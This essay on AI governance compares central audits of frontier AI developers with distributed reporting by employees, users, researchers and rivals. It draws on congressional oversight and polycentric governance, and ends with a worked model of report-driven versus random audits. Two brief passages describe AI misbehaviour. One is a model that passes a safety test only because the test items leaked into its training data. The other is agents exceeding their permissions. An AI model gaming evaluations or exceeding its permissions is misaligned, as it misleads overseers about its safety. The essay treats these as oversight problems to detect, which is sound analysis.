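# Combining central audits with distributed reporting in the oversight of frontier AI developers

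## What audits and reports each reveal about an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. There are few such companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of frontier models from eight of them as of March 2025: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. Each law sets its own threshold, usually based on the computing power used in training and the company's revenue.

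Outsiders can oversee frontier AI developers through central audits, in which a body with a mandate and access examines the company, or through distributed reporting, in which many separate people and organisations each report the part they see. Whether the two form one system or only limit each other's failures is a question for the study of polycentric governance (governance by several independent decision centres that take one another into account). Either way, they have to make up for how little developers publish about themselves.

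### What stays inside the company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power used to build their models, and about how people use the models after release. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the researchers rewrote their indicators between the two editions and scored several companies for the first time in 2025. But they also found that some companies no longer disclose information they used to share.

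Developers' internal use of their models is even harder to see. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own engineering and AI research, and there is no standard procedure for reporting this use. Internal use matters even if every released product is safe. The central argument of *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) is that a company that uses its best system to speed up its research is deciding in private what it will release next and how soon.

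Public collections of AI failures mostly leave out near misses, which are events that could have done serious harm but did not because of luck or a late catch. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described it, but it covered only tangible harm from systems already in use.

Publishing everything would be a poor solution. Brundage and colleagues point out that some details should stay confidential, such as how a model might help someone build a chemical weapon. Much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. The public therefore has to rely either on auditors to examine the developer on its behalf or on people who already have the information to report it.

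### What makes an audit central

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. In a central audit, a body with a standing mandate and access starts and directs this process.

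A model evaluation is narrower than an audit because it measures only what a model does, for example how many of a set of hacking tasks it completes. (Brundage and colleagues also use "evaluation" for measuring organisations, but the narrow sense is more common.) An audit can include evaluations, but it also covers questions that testing the model can't answer, such as whether the developer ran its own tests under the conditions it published, or whether the bad results reached the person who approved the release.

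Internal audits differ from external audits in who receives the findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that reports directly to the company's board and is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information, which is deeper access than most outsiders ever get. The public learns of the findings only if the company chooses to disclose them. An internal audit is still internal if the company outsources it to another firm.

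Unlike an audit, which has a scope, a closing date and a finding, continuous supervision is a standing relationship with a firm. A bank supervisor, for example, receives information regularly and can raise a concern at any time. Brundage and colleagues would like auditing to move somewhat closer to supervision, with automated monitoring between deep examinations and a fresh review after a major release or a serious incident.

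Whether an audit is central depends on who directs the inquiry, so a private auditor can conduct one. If a public authority sets the auditor's questions and receives its findings, the audit is central no matter who pays the staff. If the auditor answers only to the developer that hired it, the audit is central in a weak sense at best. As of January 2026, outsiders with privileged access usually worked under this weaker arrangement. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, under which developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An assessor under such a contract may do honest and useful work but never examine a question the developer left out of the scope.

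What an audit can reveal also depends on how much access the auditors have. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Only at the highest could auditors rule out that the company had materially deceived them, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A clean finding today therefore means roughly that the auditors found no problem in what the company showed them. Such limited checks are still useful. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. They are arguing for more auditing, however, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI models.

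### Who can report, and what keeps them quiet

*Employees* see more than any other individuals. An engineer may know that a safety test failed, or that managers pressured the safety team to sign off early. An insider who discloses this to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower. Employees may be deterred by a confidentiality agreement or by the risk to their job, company shares and reputation in a small industry. They may also doubt their concerns because each team sees only part of the work, or assume that someone more senior already knows. Bommasani and colleagues treat clear legal protection for whistleblowers as one of the main ways to learn more than companies choose to disclose.

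*Victims* know the harm firsthand but often know little about its cause. A patient who acted on false medical advice from a chatbot can describe the advice and the injury. A company that was hacked may not know that an AI model wrote the attack, let alone whose model it was. Complaining takes time and proof, and a hacked company may not want its customers to find out.

*Users* far outnumber the others. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 billion consumer users within three years. Users run into odd behaviour that no test team would think to look for. When they don't report it, it is mostly out of indifference, since a user who gets a strange answer closes the window. Some keep quiet because they enjoy using the flaw they found.

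*Outside researchers* deliberately search for problems. They can show that a safeguard fails and tell others how to reproduce the failure, which makes their reports unusually easy to check. But they can only test what the developer has made accessible, which excludes models used only internally. Testing may also breach a product's terms of service, and the developer may respond by closing the researcher's account or threatening legal action. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are promises or rules that protect good-faith research from these consequences, as do Brundage and colleagues.

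Rival developers have the expertise to recognise a danger in someone else's system, often because they have met it in their own. Reporting the danger may mean admitting that they have had the same problem, and helping a competitor for nothing in return. Kolt and colleagues suggest a reciprocal arrangement in which only developers that contribute safety information receive any. Developers would share information about risks, harms and mitigations with each other, but would give commercially sensitive facts about how they build their models only to government.

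Finally, *developers report on themselves*. An incident report is a notice that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred, and the law often obliges the developer to send it. Such reports count as distributed because an authority collects them from many companies, each of which sees only its own systems. Developers know more than any other source, including about near misses, but they also have the most to lose, through lawsuits, lost customers and damaged reputations. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five landed in the middle of their index. They suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low rank and see little to gain from a high one.

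### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have studied a similar choice in how the United States Congress oversees government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrol" from "fire alarm" oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses the distinction and quotes their definitions. In police patrol oversight, Congress on its own initiative "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" to find and discourage violations. The manual's example is the yearly budget hearing. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do, accuse them of violations and seek a remedy. The manual's example is from 2014, when reports of long waits and patient deaths at veterans' hospitals led Congress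 to investigate and legislate.

McCubbins and Schwartz held that legislators prefer alarms to patrols. Magazinnik explains their argument in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Members of Congress want re-election, so they want credit for solving problems their voters care about. A patrol takes up their time with a sample of everything, most of which no voter has complained about. An alarm leaves the monitoring to interest groups and brings in only the cases that matter to somebody. Congress may therefore have its agencies well under control even when it seems to be doing nothing.

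*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) is the main reply, which McCubbins co-wrote a decade later. It examines when a legislator can learn from an alarm, given that whoever sounds it may be lying. In the model, policies are points on a line from 0 to 1. An agency proposes a change, and the legislator must accept it or keep the status quo without knowing where the proposal falls on the line. An informed party claims that the proposal is better or worse for her than the status quo. With probability *v*, someone else reveals the truth and a liar incurs a penalty *t*, so the expected penalty for lying is *t* × *v*. The legislator can also spend resources to find out for herself, which corresponds to the police patrol.

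In an invented example, the penalty for a lie is 0.4 and the chance of exposure is one in four. The expected penalty is then 0.1, so no one will lie to shift policy by less than that. When the legislator hears "better", she cannot be sure it is true, but she can rule out every proposal that is worse for her and within 0.1 of the status quo. If the chance of exposure were zero, the expected penalty would be zero too, and she would learn nothing from hearing "better", however large the penalty.

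Lupia and McCubbins find four things that help a listener judge a report: a penalty for lying, a visible sacrifice by someone who knows the facts, a speaker whose interests are close to the listener's, and a chance of verification. Outside a few extreme cases, no single one is essential, but a report with none of them is useless. An engineer who gives up a job at an AI developer to speak has made a visible sacrifice and deserves a hearing. A rival gives up little by making an accusation and has its own interests in doing so, so the accusation's worth depends almost entirely on whether someone can check it, which requires access if it concerns anything inside the developer. An anonymous complaint from a user meets few of the four conditions, and those only weakly, until other users report the same thing.

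The model also depends on the alarm-raiser knowing what is going on. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994), a short comment on the model, distinguishes organised interests, which have the expertise to understand what an agency is doing, from unorganised ones, which must spend effort to find out. AI users are among the least organised interests. Groups that watch an agency also have legal rights to information about its decisions, whereas most of the important information at an AI developer is a trade secret. An alarm must come from someone who has noticed the harm and whom others have reason to believe, and most of the people who could notice harm at a frontier developer work for it.

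### What each one misses

An auditor might spend March carefully examining the chatbot a developer sells and reach a favourable finding. In April, the developer might start using a stronger, unreleased model to work on the developer's research code, with wider permissions and fewer safeguards than any customer would get. The audit would be right about everything it covered but would miss the more dangerous system, because it covered only the product and used only evidence gathered by the end of March.

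Both parts of that scenario are plausible. Gomez and colleagues report that current external assurance largely leaves out the risks of using frontier models internally before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that where legal rules exempt "research" and cover "deployment", a system in daily internal use can be treated as research. On timing, Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days, or about three between one yearly audit and the next. An engineer on the research team, however, could have reported the April model the day it came into use.

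Reports fail in a different way, because they can't reveal a problem that no one has noticed. For example, the questions in a developer's safety test may end up in the training data for its next model. The model learns to refuse those particular requests, passes the test and goes on sale, but still gives a dangerous answer to a slightly different request. Staff see a good score, users see a polite chatbot, and no one has been harmed yet. The authority that collects reports receives none, even though no one is hiding anything or afraid to speak, and it can't tell from the lack of reports whether the model is safe. Wan and colleagues found that none of their 13 companies adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests. To find the overlap, someone has to go into the company and search the training data for the test questions, without waiting for a complaint.

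## Polycentric governance, and the difference between integration and balance

Audits and reports miss different things, so a government overseeing AI developers has good reason to use both. It must then decide how closely to connect the auditors with the people who receive reports. Scholars of city government argued over a similar problem earlier. Around 1960, a large American metropolitan area had many governments, including cities, counties and special districts. Reformers saw waste and disorder, and wanted to merge them into one.

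In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) objected that reformers should find out how an area's many governments dealt with one another before treating their number as a problem. They called such an area a polycentric political system, meaning one with many centres of decision that are formally independent of each other. The centres may compete, sign contracts, run joint projects, or take disputes to a body that can settle them. They function as a system to the extent that they do these things and their dealings become regular enough to predict. Whether the centres in a particular place function as a system or ignore one another is an empirical question, and no one can answer it from an organisation chart.

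In the original essay, the centres turn to "central mechanisms" to settle conflicts. Vincent Ostrom's reprint in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991) has "mediating mechanisms" instead. The later wording is broader, because it covers a mediator whom both parties merely trust as well as a court with power over them. It is also more useful for AI, since no court or agency has authority over every frontier developer.

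The same test applies to audits and reports. Suppose one agency audits a developer and another collects incident reports about it. If the auditors plan their year without reading the incident reports, and the second agency never learns what the audit found, the two mechanisms do not form a system, even if each agency does its own job well.

Most people who report, such as an engineer who writes to an agency, are not centres of decision themselves. If a million users send complaints to one office, and only that office can act on them, it still makes all the decisions even though the evidence comes from many sources. The number of centres grows when reports also reach others who can act on them, such as a court, a second regulator, or a rival developer that finds and fixes the same flaw in its own model.

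### Decentralisation and field offices

In a polycentric system, no single body can take back the powers of the rest. People often call such systems "decentralised", but decentralisation usually means that a central government has given some of its powers to lower bodies and could take them back. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, distinguished polycentric from monocentric systems by who holds final authority. In a monocentric system, one office has an ultimate monopoly on making, enforcing and changing the law, whereas in a polycentric system many officials have limited and fairly autonomous powers, so those who rule must also obey rules that someone else enforces. Ostrom credited the word to Michael Polanyi, who had contrasted order by command with order in which people adjust to one another under general rules.

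A hierarchy with field offices can look polycentric from outside. Ostrom and colleagues accepted that a single metropolitan government, nicknamed "Gargantua", would suit big services such as harbours and airports, but they doubted that it would respond to its smaller communities. Residents might wait two or three years for a new pavement even when they were paying for it themselves. Gargantua could open local offices, but these would still be part of the same hierarchy. Ostrom later gave two reasons why orders and information go astray in any such hierarchy. The people at the top have more to decide than they can handle, and their subordinates slant what they pass upward to please them.

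An AI regulator could make this mistake with a whistleblower hotline. The staff who answer the calls might work for the regulator's head of enforcement, who decides which reports deserve attention. If an engineer reports a serious fault at a developer that the head cleared a month earlier, the head has an obvious reason to suppress the report, and the staff have nowhere else to send it. The regulator has many sources but only one centre. An independent office that could publish the report or refer it to a court would be a second centre, even with a tenth of the budget.

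Real arrangements are usually mixed. Ostrom allowed that a mainly monocentric system can contain polycentric parts, and vice versa. The important question in a given case is who can overrule whom on which issues.

### Conditions for a working system

Independent centres that take account of one another can still perform badly. Ostrom named three conditions that a polycentric system must meet to perform efficiently. Its units must match the scale of the problems they deal with, they must cooperate on tasks that benefit them jointly, and there must be some other arrangement for resolving conflicts they can't resolve themselves.

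The condition about scale is the hardest to meet for AI. In the 1961 essay, Ostrom and colleagues gave the example of Pasadena, which suffered badly from smog but could not control it because the air over southern California moved across the city boundary. Responsibility for smog control passed to county districts and then increasingly to the state. A national AI regulator faces the same problem whenever a developer trains its models in another country.

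Some of the best evidence in favour of many centres comes from policing. In the 1970s, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the reformers' claims on police departments in several American cities. They found no case of a large centralised department doing better than smaller ones that served similar neighbourhoods. But the most efficient metropolitan areas had many departments for direct services such as patrols and only a few providers of supporting services such as crime laboratories. By analogy, many bodies might receive reports about AI developers while only a few do the expensive technical testing. The analogy is loose, since residents can judge their police far more easily than users can judge a model.

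Elinor Ostrom is better known for her later work on fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that people share. Communities that had managed such resources for a long time tended to have three features relevant to AI oversight. Their monitors were users or answered to the users. Their penalties started small and grew with repeated or serious offences. Where the resource was large, small organisations sat within bigger ones. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (2023) describes this last feature as nested tiers of decision-makers who coordinate under a shared set of rules.

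Graduated penalties carry over to AI fairly well. A regulator that can only send a polite letter or impose a ban will mostly send letters. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends that supervisors of AI developers be able to escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and adds that the milder steps work only if the company believes the supervisor will use the stronger ones. It gives Credit Suisse as a cautionary case, in which the Swiss supervisor had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

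The finding about monitors applies much less well to AI. In a fishery, the fishers being monitored go hungry if the fish run out, so a monitor who answers to them answers to people who want the rules to work. The staff and shareholders of an AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a dangerous model, and a monitor who answered only to developers would answer to those with the most to gain from lax rules. To reproduce what made the fisheries work, AI monitors would have to answer to the people who bear the risk, but those people are too numerous and scattered to hire or dismiss anyone except through a government.

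Ostrom admitted in 1972 that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected the general rules within which independent centres adjust to one another, a gap in the original theory that matters even more in AI oversight. Buyers and sellers in a market can't adjust to one another without property law and contracts. For audits and reports, someone must likewise settle who has to send what to whom, and what the recipient then has to do.

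### Polycentric proposals for AI

The early work on AI was about relations between international bodies. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared AI with other fields of international cooperation. World trade has one dominant institution, the World Trade Organization, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. They found that a central body has more political power and avoids duplicate work, but is slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A central body can also be brittle, because if it fails, everything that depends on it fails too, and the failure may discredit later attempts. Scattered institutions fail completely only if they all fail at once.

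Separate institutions can work against each other, however. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases and so created a problem for climate negotiators. Governments took decades to agree on an amendment that dealt with the conflict. Similar conflicts could arise in AI oversight. For example, a privacy regulator might order a developer to delete its users' conversations while a safety regulator needs them to investigate an incident.

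Cihon and colleagues were unsure whether the various bodies would sort this out on their own. Trade agreements did come together in the World Trade Organization, but that took decades. They recommended watching for three things: whether the rules of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies take steps to coordinate, and whether they fill gaps in coverage. These tests let researchers measure what was an open empirical question about cities, and they apply just as well to auditors and reporting offices within one country.

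More recent proposals deal with the developers directly. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it are in different hands, with no structure to connect them. Companies build AI and make the decisions, while evaluators can inspect and warn but can't stop anything. Governments can regulate only within their borders. The paper proposes a polycentric approach in which each centre uses the power it already has. For instance, investors can withhold funding, and hospitals and banks can refuse to buy from a developer that won't say who is able to halt a release.

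A polycentric approach can use the tools on that list without a new law, but no one is obliged to use them. A pension fund, for example, may ask a developer awkward questions and keep its shares whatever the answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that voluntary steps are only a start. They would have companies first publish who holds which powers, then sign contracts that give an outsider the power to stop certain actions, and finally come under a statute. A contract alone would be weakest when it was most needed, because a company facing a very costly stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere.

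*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It borrows from the separation of powers and federalism to propose checks and balances among all four. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Elinor Ostrom's principles to how a firm should manage its own AI agents. Neither work examines how an auditor should use a report. All of this writing is about how institutions might be designed, while the empirical research on polycentric governance has often concerned rivers and seas.

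### Where the comparison with cities breaks down

Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors had in mind Los Angeles, with its many cities of moderate size, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers, some of them among the richest companies in the world. Cihon and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that computing power and machine learning expertise were already highly concentrated. A company with a large share of both can send lawyers and engineers to every forum at once, which few charities or small countries can afford.

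Larger size also weakens the usual penalty for bad service, the loss of members. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model of groups with a self-interested leader. In the simplest version, *m* members, including the leader, share a fixed cost *κ* equally, so each pays *κ*/*m*. If one member leaves, the leader's share rises by *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)). With a cost of 100 and five members, a departure costs the leader 5. With fifty members, it costs about 0.04. Above a certain size, the risk of losing one member is too small to deter the leader from cheating.

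The model leaves out a great deal, and the researchers explored it with simulated groups of AI agents, not real institutions. Still, its logic is hard to dispute for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because no company will change its safety practices to keep one of them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that auditing, legal sanctions or many people leaving together could keep a larger group's leader accountable. Since closing one account achieves so little, there is a reason to give unhappy users somewhere to report problems.

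The same arithmetic gives a private auditor a strong reason to keep its clients happy. If it has only five developers as clients, losing any one of them hurts. In the cities that Ostrom and colleagues studied, competition between suppliers helped the public because the buyer represented the public. After 1954, for example, the new city of Lakewood could buy police patrols from Los Angeles County at a set price, and could find another supplier or provide the service itself if it was dissatisfied. When a developer hires its own evaluator, the buyer is the company under examination, so more competition between evaluators could make them more eager to please the developer.

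Rosenbacke and colleagues would remove part of this dependence by having all participating developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body. The assessors would still depend on the developer for access and for help in understanding what they see, and many would have worked for a developer or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that rules can only make this dependence smaller and more visible. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions and so have an interest in more review, but the concession goes against that interest.

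In 2008 Julia Black, a scholar of regulation, raised a different worry: when many bodies share the work of regulating, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, and the bodies may answer to audiences that want incompatible things. Suppose that a model causes serious harm after an audit. The developer can point to its clean audit, the auditor to the limits of its scope, and the agency that collects incident reports can say that it never received one, and all of them may be telling the truth. *Who Can Say No?* proposes recording every consequential decision in advance, with the name of the person who took it and what any critic said. This would help most with decisions inside the developer and less with omissions by outside bodies, which may never have decided anything.

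The last difficulty is that someone who can choose between forums may choose the weakest. Cihon and colleagues describe how states move an issue to a powerless forum to satisfy the public at home without accepting real limits. A developer that could pick its auditor or regulator would be tempted to do the same. But a choice of forums can also help when an issue has stalled. Campaigners frustrated by slow talks on autonomous weapons threatened to take the subject to a new forum, as others had done with the treaty that banned landmines. AI oversight should therefore let an employee whom one agency has ignored try another, but should not let a developer seek out a more lenient inspector.

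### The case for integration

These objections don't settle how closely audits and reports should be joined. A *linking rule* requires one mechanism to act on what the other produces, for example by requiring an auditor to investigate every credible report. *Integration* uses linking rules to make audits and reports change how the other works. *Balance* runs the two separately, so that each only limits the other's failures. Supporters of integration and supporters of balance both want audits and reports, but they disagree about the linking rules.

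The argument for integration starts from two premises that defenders of balance can mostly accept. Auditors and reporters hold different evidence, and that evidence is more useful when combined. For instance, an engineer may know that a failed test was left out of the records, while an auditor could study those records for months without suspecting a gap.

The contested premise is that organisations will not combine audits with reports unless a rule requires it. A surprising report threatens an audit team's plan, deadline and budget, and may also reflect badly on its last audit. If the law only permits auditors to consider reports, the busiest and most cautious teams will have good excuses not to. The premise is plausible but not always true. An ambitious auditor may follow every lead without any rule, and a reluctant one may satisfy a duty to respond by sending the same letter each time.

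In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", which goes further than a duty to respond. They saw advantages in regulators cooperating with firms, but also a danger that cooperation would turn into capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firm. To prevent this, they proposed adding a public interest group as a third party. The group would see the information the regulator sees, join negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and be able to take legal action as the regulator can. It could then check how the regulator handles complaints as well as make them.

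For an AI developer, the third party might be a safety charity or a body that represents employees. If the regulator dropped a complaint for no good reason, this group could read the file and take the developer to court. But the file may contain trade secrets, or instructions that would help someone build a weapon, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Someone also has to choose the group, and a developer would prefer a friendly one. A more limited arrangement would give the group the regulator's reasons and the outcome of each complaint, while the dangerous technical details stay with cleared staff.

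Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin offer a different model of integration, which they call experimentalist governance. A central body and local ones agree on broad goals. The local bodies choose their own methods, report regularly on their performance, and have their results compared with those of their peers. The central body then revises the goals and the methods of measurement based on the comparison. Reports can therefore change the standard that everyone has to meet, as well as start investigations.

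For instance, a regulator might require every developer to detect when an AI agent exceeds its permissions, without saying how. One developer might rely on automated monitors and another on human reviewers. If their reports showed that the monitors kept missing one kind of violation, the regulator could tell every auditor to test for it. This approach suits a field in which no one yet knows the best methods. It works less well if the reports are mostly flattering, and with so few developers it may be hard to tell whether a method is better or just had good results by chance. Developers also report on themselves, so finding problems they hide would require another source of information.

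### The case for balance

Defenders of balance argue that any method of watching a developer will sometimes miss something, and that beyond a certain point it costs too much to improve it. Adding a second method, even an imperfect one, may be better. Martin Landau made this argument about public administration in 1969, when reformers generally treated duplication as waste. He borrowed from engineers, who build reliable machines out of unreliable parts by adding spares that seem redundant until another part fails.

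Combining audits with reports gives less protection when the two tend to fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each misses a dangerous fault one time in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both miss it one time in 25. But suppose half of each mechanism's misses have a single shared cause, such as a project so secret that it appears in no records and only a few loyal employees know of it. That cause alone makes both fail one time in ten, and in total both miss the fault about one time in nine. Each mechanism is as good as before, but both miss the fault nearly three times as often.

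The case for balance therefore depends on audits and reporting being independent. Whether rules that link them destroy that independence is disputed, but they certainly can. An auditor that inspects only in response to reports will miss problems that no one reports, including those no one has noticed. Employees who expect every report to bring an inspection may stop reporting small mistakes, especially their own. If both mechanisms use one database, a single error or corrupt official can remove a case from both.

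But audits and reporting can be linked without making either unable to act without the other. Suppose an auditor must investigate credible reports but must also choose a fixed share of its inspections independently of them. The reports add to what the auditor knows, and if they stop, the other inspections continue. A rule that made the auditor's whole budget depend on the number of reports would also link the two, but it would be much more dangerous. The dispute is therefore partly about how links are designed. The case for integration is stronger the more a link passes on information, and the case for balance is stronger the more it leaves one mechanism unable to act without the other.

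Completely separating audits from reporting also has a drawback. One mechanism can back up the other only if it can do some of the same work, and reports that no one with access ever checks are a poor substitute for an audit. Defenders of balance therefore need a separate body that can act on the reports it receives, for example by publishing a warning or going to court.

### When each monitor relies on the other

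Both sides assume that the first monitor will try as hard as before when a second is added. Scott Sagan challenged this in a 2004 article about security at nuclear facilities. He argued that adding guards can make a site less secure. The guards may share a weakness, or one of them may be a thief. Each may relax because they think another is watching. And managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

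This can happen in many ways in the oversight of AI developers. An engineer who sees auditors in the building may assume that they already know about the failed test, while the auditors may assume that an engineer would have told them. A government may cut the inspection budget because it has set up a line for whistleblowers, and the developer may release its models sooner because so many people are checking them. In the earlier example, audits and reports each missed one fault in five. If auditors and engineers relax so much that each method misses half, both methods will miss one fault in four, even if their failures are otherwise unrelated, which is worse than the one in five that a single attentive monitor would miss.

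Something similar happened in aviation. *Who Can Say No?* recalls that the American regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Relying on the company itself is worse than two outside monitors relying on each other, but the temptation is the same, because using someone else's check takes less work than doing one's own.

Sagan's argument is a problem for both balance and integration. Formal separation doesn't prevent the slackening he describes, because two agencies with separate staff, budgets and laws can still each count on the other. Under integration, regular contact can build the confidence that leads people to relax. The remedy has to act on effort directly. An auditor could send test reports through a developer's channels to see whether anyone responds, and a separate body could publish how many inspections the auditor began without a tip. How often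 monitors slacken is another empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a well-funded agency and one looking for cuts to make.

### Four questions for each case

These arguments suggest what to look for in an actual regime, but none provides a ready-made test. The four questions below are meant for comparing the cases that follow and are not drawn from a published framework.

1. Must the auditor respond to a report?
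2. Does the auditor check that reporting channels work?
3. Can reports reach the auditor without the developer's permission?
4. Does each mechanism still work if the other fails?

Questions 1 and 2 measure integration, one in each direction. A yes to question 1 requires a duty, such as having to open an inquiry or give written reasons for refusing, rather than just permission to consider reports. A yes to question 2 requires the auditor to do more than confirm that the developer has a whistleblowing policy. The auditor might interview staff in private, send a test report, or trace what happened to last year's complaints.

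Questions 3 and 4 measure independence. For an incident report that the developer writes and sends itself, the answer to question 3 is no, however strict the deadline, because the developer decides what goes into it. The answer can be yes for an employee's legal right to contact the auditor directly. Question 4 has to be asked about both the auditor and the reports. Would the auditor still inspect if no reports arrived for a year? Would reports still reach someone able to act if the auditor were incompetent, captured or abolished?

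If the answer to all four questions is yes, the regime is integrated and keeps the protection that balance is meant to provide. If only questions 3 and 4 get a yes, the regime is balanced but not integrated. If only questions 1 and 2 do, the mechanisms are closely joined, but the developer controls what passes between them, and when one fails the other probably will too. Many answers will be partial. Because a law may impose a duty that no one has yet carried out, the answers have to cover what people have done as well as what the rules require.

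## When reports make audits better: a worked example and two field experiments

A duty to follow up reports helps an auditor only if doing so uncovers breaches more often than choosing audits at random would. A hypothetical example shows when it does.

### A developer with 20 projects

Suppose a developer has 20 projects, two of which seriously breach its safety rules, and an auditor has time to examine four. Assume for simplicity that an audit always finds a breach if there is one. An auditor who picks four projects at random will find 4 × 2/20 = 0.4 breaches on average, or two in every five rounds.

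Now suppose the staff send reports. They report a project with a breach half the time and a clean project one time in ten, because they have misunderstood something or dislike a colleague. On average, the auditor receives one report about a real breach and 1.8 about clean projects. Following them all up takes 2.8 audits and finds one breach. The auditor assigns the remaining 1.2 audits at random among the 17.2 unreported projects, which contain the other breach, and finds another 0.07 breaches on average. The total of about 1.07 is more than two and a half times what random choice finds, even though nearly two-thirds of the reports were wrong.

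Fear of dismissal can eliminate this gain. If it makes staff who know of a breach report it only one time in ten, a project with a breach is no more likely to attract a report than a clean one. Following the reports is then no better than choosing projects at random, and the yield returns to 0.4. If these staff never report, all the reports are about clean projects. The auditor then wastes 1.8 audits on those projects and finds about 0.24 breaches, fewer than the 0.4 it would find by ignoring the reports.

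Too many false reports also do damage. If staff report half of the clean projects as well as half of the breaches, only one of the ten reports is right. The auditor can follow up four of the ten, and again finds 0.4 breaches on average.

Let *r* be the chance that staff report a project with a breach and *f* the chance that they report a clean one. The share of reported projects that have a breach is 2*r*/(2*r* + 18*f*), so reports improve on the 2 in 20 of random choice only when *r* is greater than *f*. This can be true even if most reports are mistaken. But a developer can push *r* down to *f* or below by frightening the people who know the most, and the auditor may not notice because reports about clean projects keep arriving.

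### Why some audits should stay random

An auditor can guard against this by using only some of its audits to follow up reports. The table compares an auditor that always puts reports first with one that uses at most two audits on reports and assigns the rest at random to projects it has not yet examined. The last row shows the worst case, in which everyone who knows of a breach is too afraid to report it and the auditor receives many complaints about clean projects.

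| Chance that staff report a breach | Chance that staff report a clean project | Breaches found, reports first | Breaches found, at least two audits random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |

Keeping two audits random reduces the yield by about a fifth when the reports are good. In the worst case, only the random audits find anything. A hostile developer could try to bring that case about, for example by punishing serious complaints and encouraging trivial ones.

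Random audits can also show whether the absence of a report is evidence that a project has no breach. When reporting works as in the first row, about 6 per cent of unreported projects have a breach. When fear silences everyone who knows of a breach, as in the third row, the figure is 11 per cent. With two random audits in each round, the auditor would find a breach in an unreported project about once in nine rounds in the first case and once in four or five in the second. Telling the two cases apart at a single developer would therefore take many years. An auditor who wanted an answer sooner would have to pool results from several developers or ask staff directly whether they feel able to report.

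Random audits also protect the people who report. In the first row, if the auditor puts reports first, a manager who sees auditors arrive can be 70 per cent sure that someone on the project complained. If two audits are kept random, the manager can be only about 50 per cent sure. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game between an authority, someone who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who could report it. The suspect can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the authority intervenes. The more closely interventions follow reports, the more an intervention reveals about who reported, and the better the suspect can target the threat. If an auditor responds to every report, people may therefore stop reporting.

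They propose blurring the response on purpose, so that an intervention sometimes happens without a report and a report sometimes brings no intervention. An earlier version of the paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), recommends first getting monitors to complain, then stepping up enforcement without letting each intervention reveal any more than before. An AI auditor could apply this by initially choosing a large share of its audits at random and, as its budget grew, adding random audits along with those that follow up reports.

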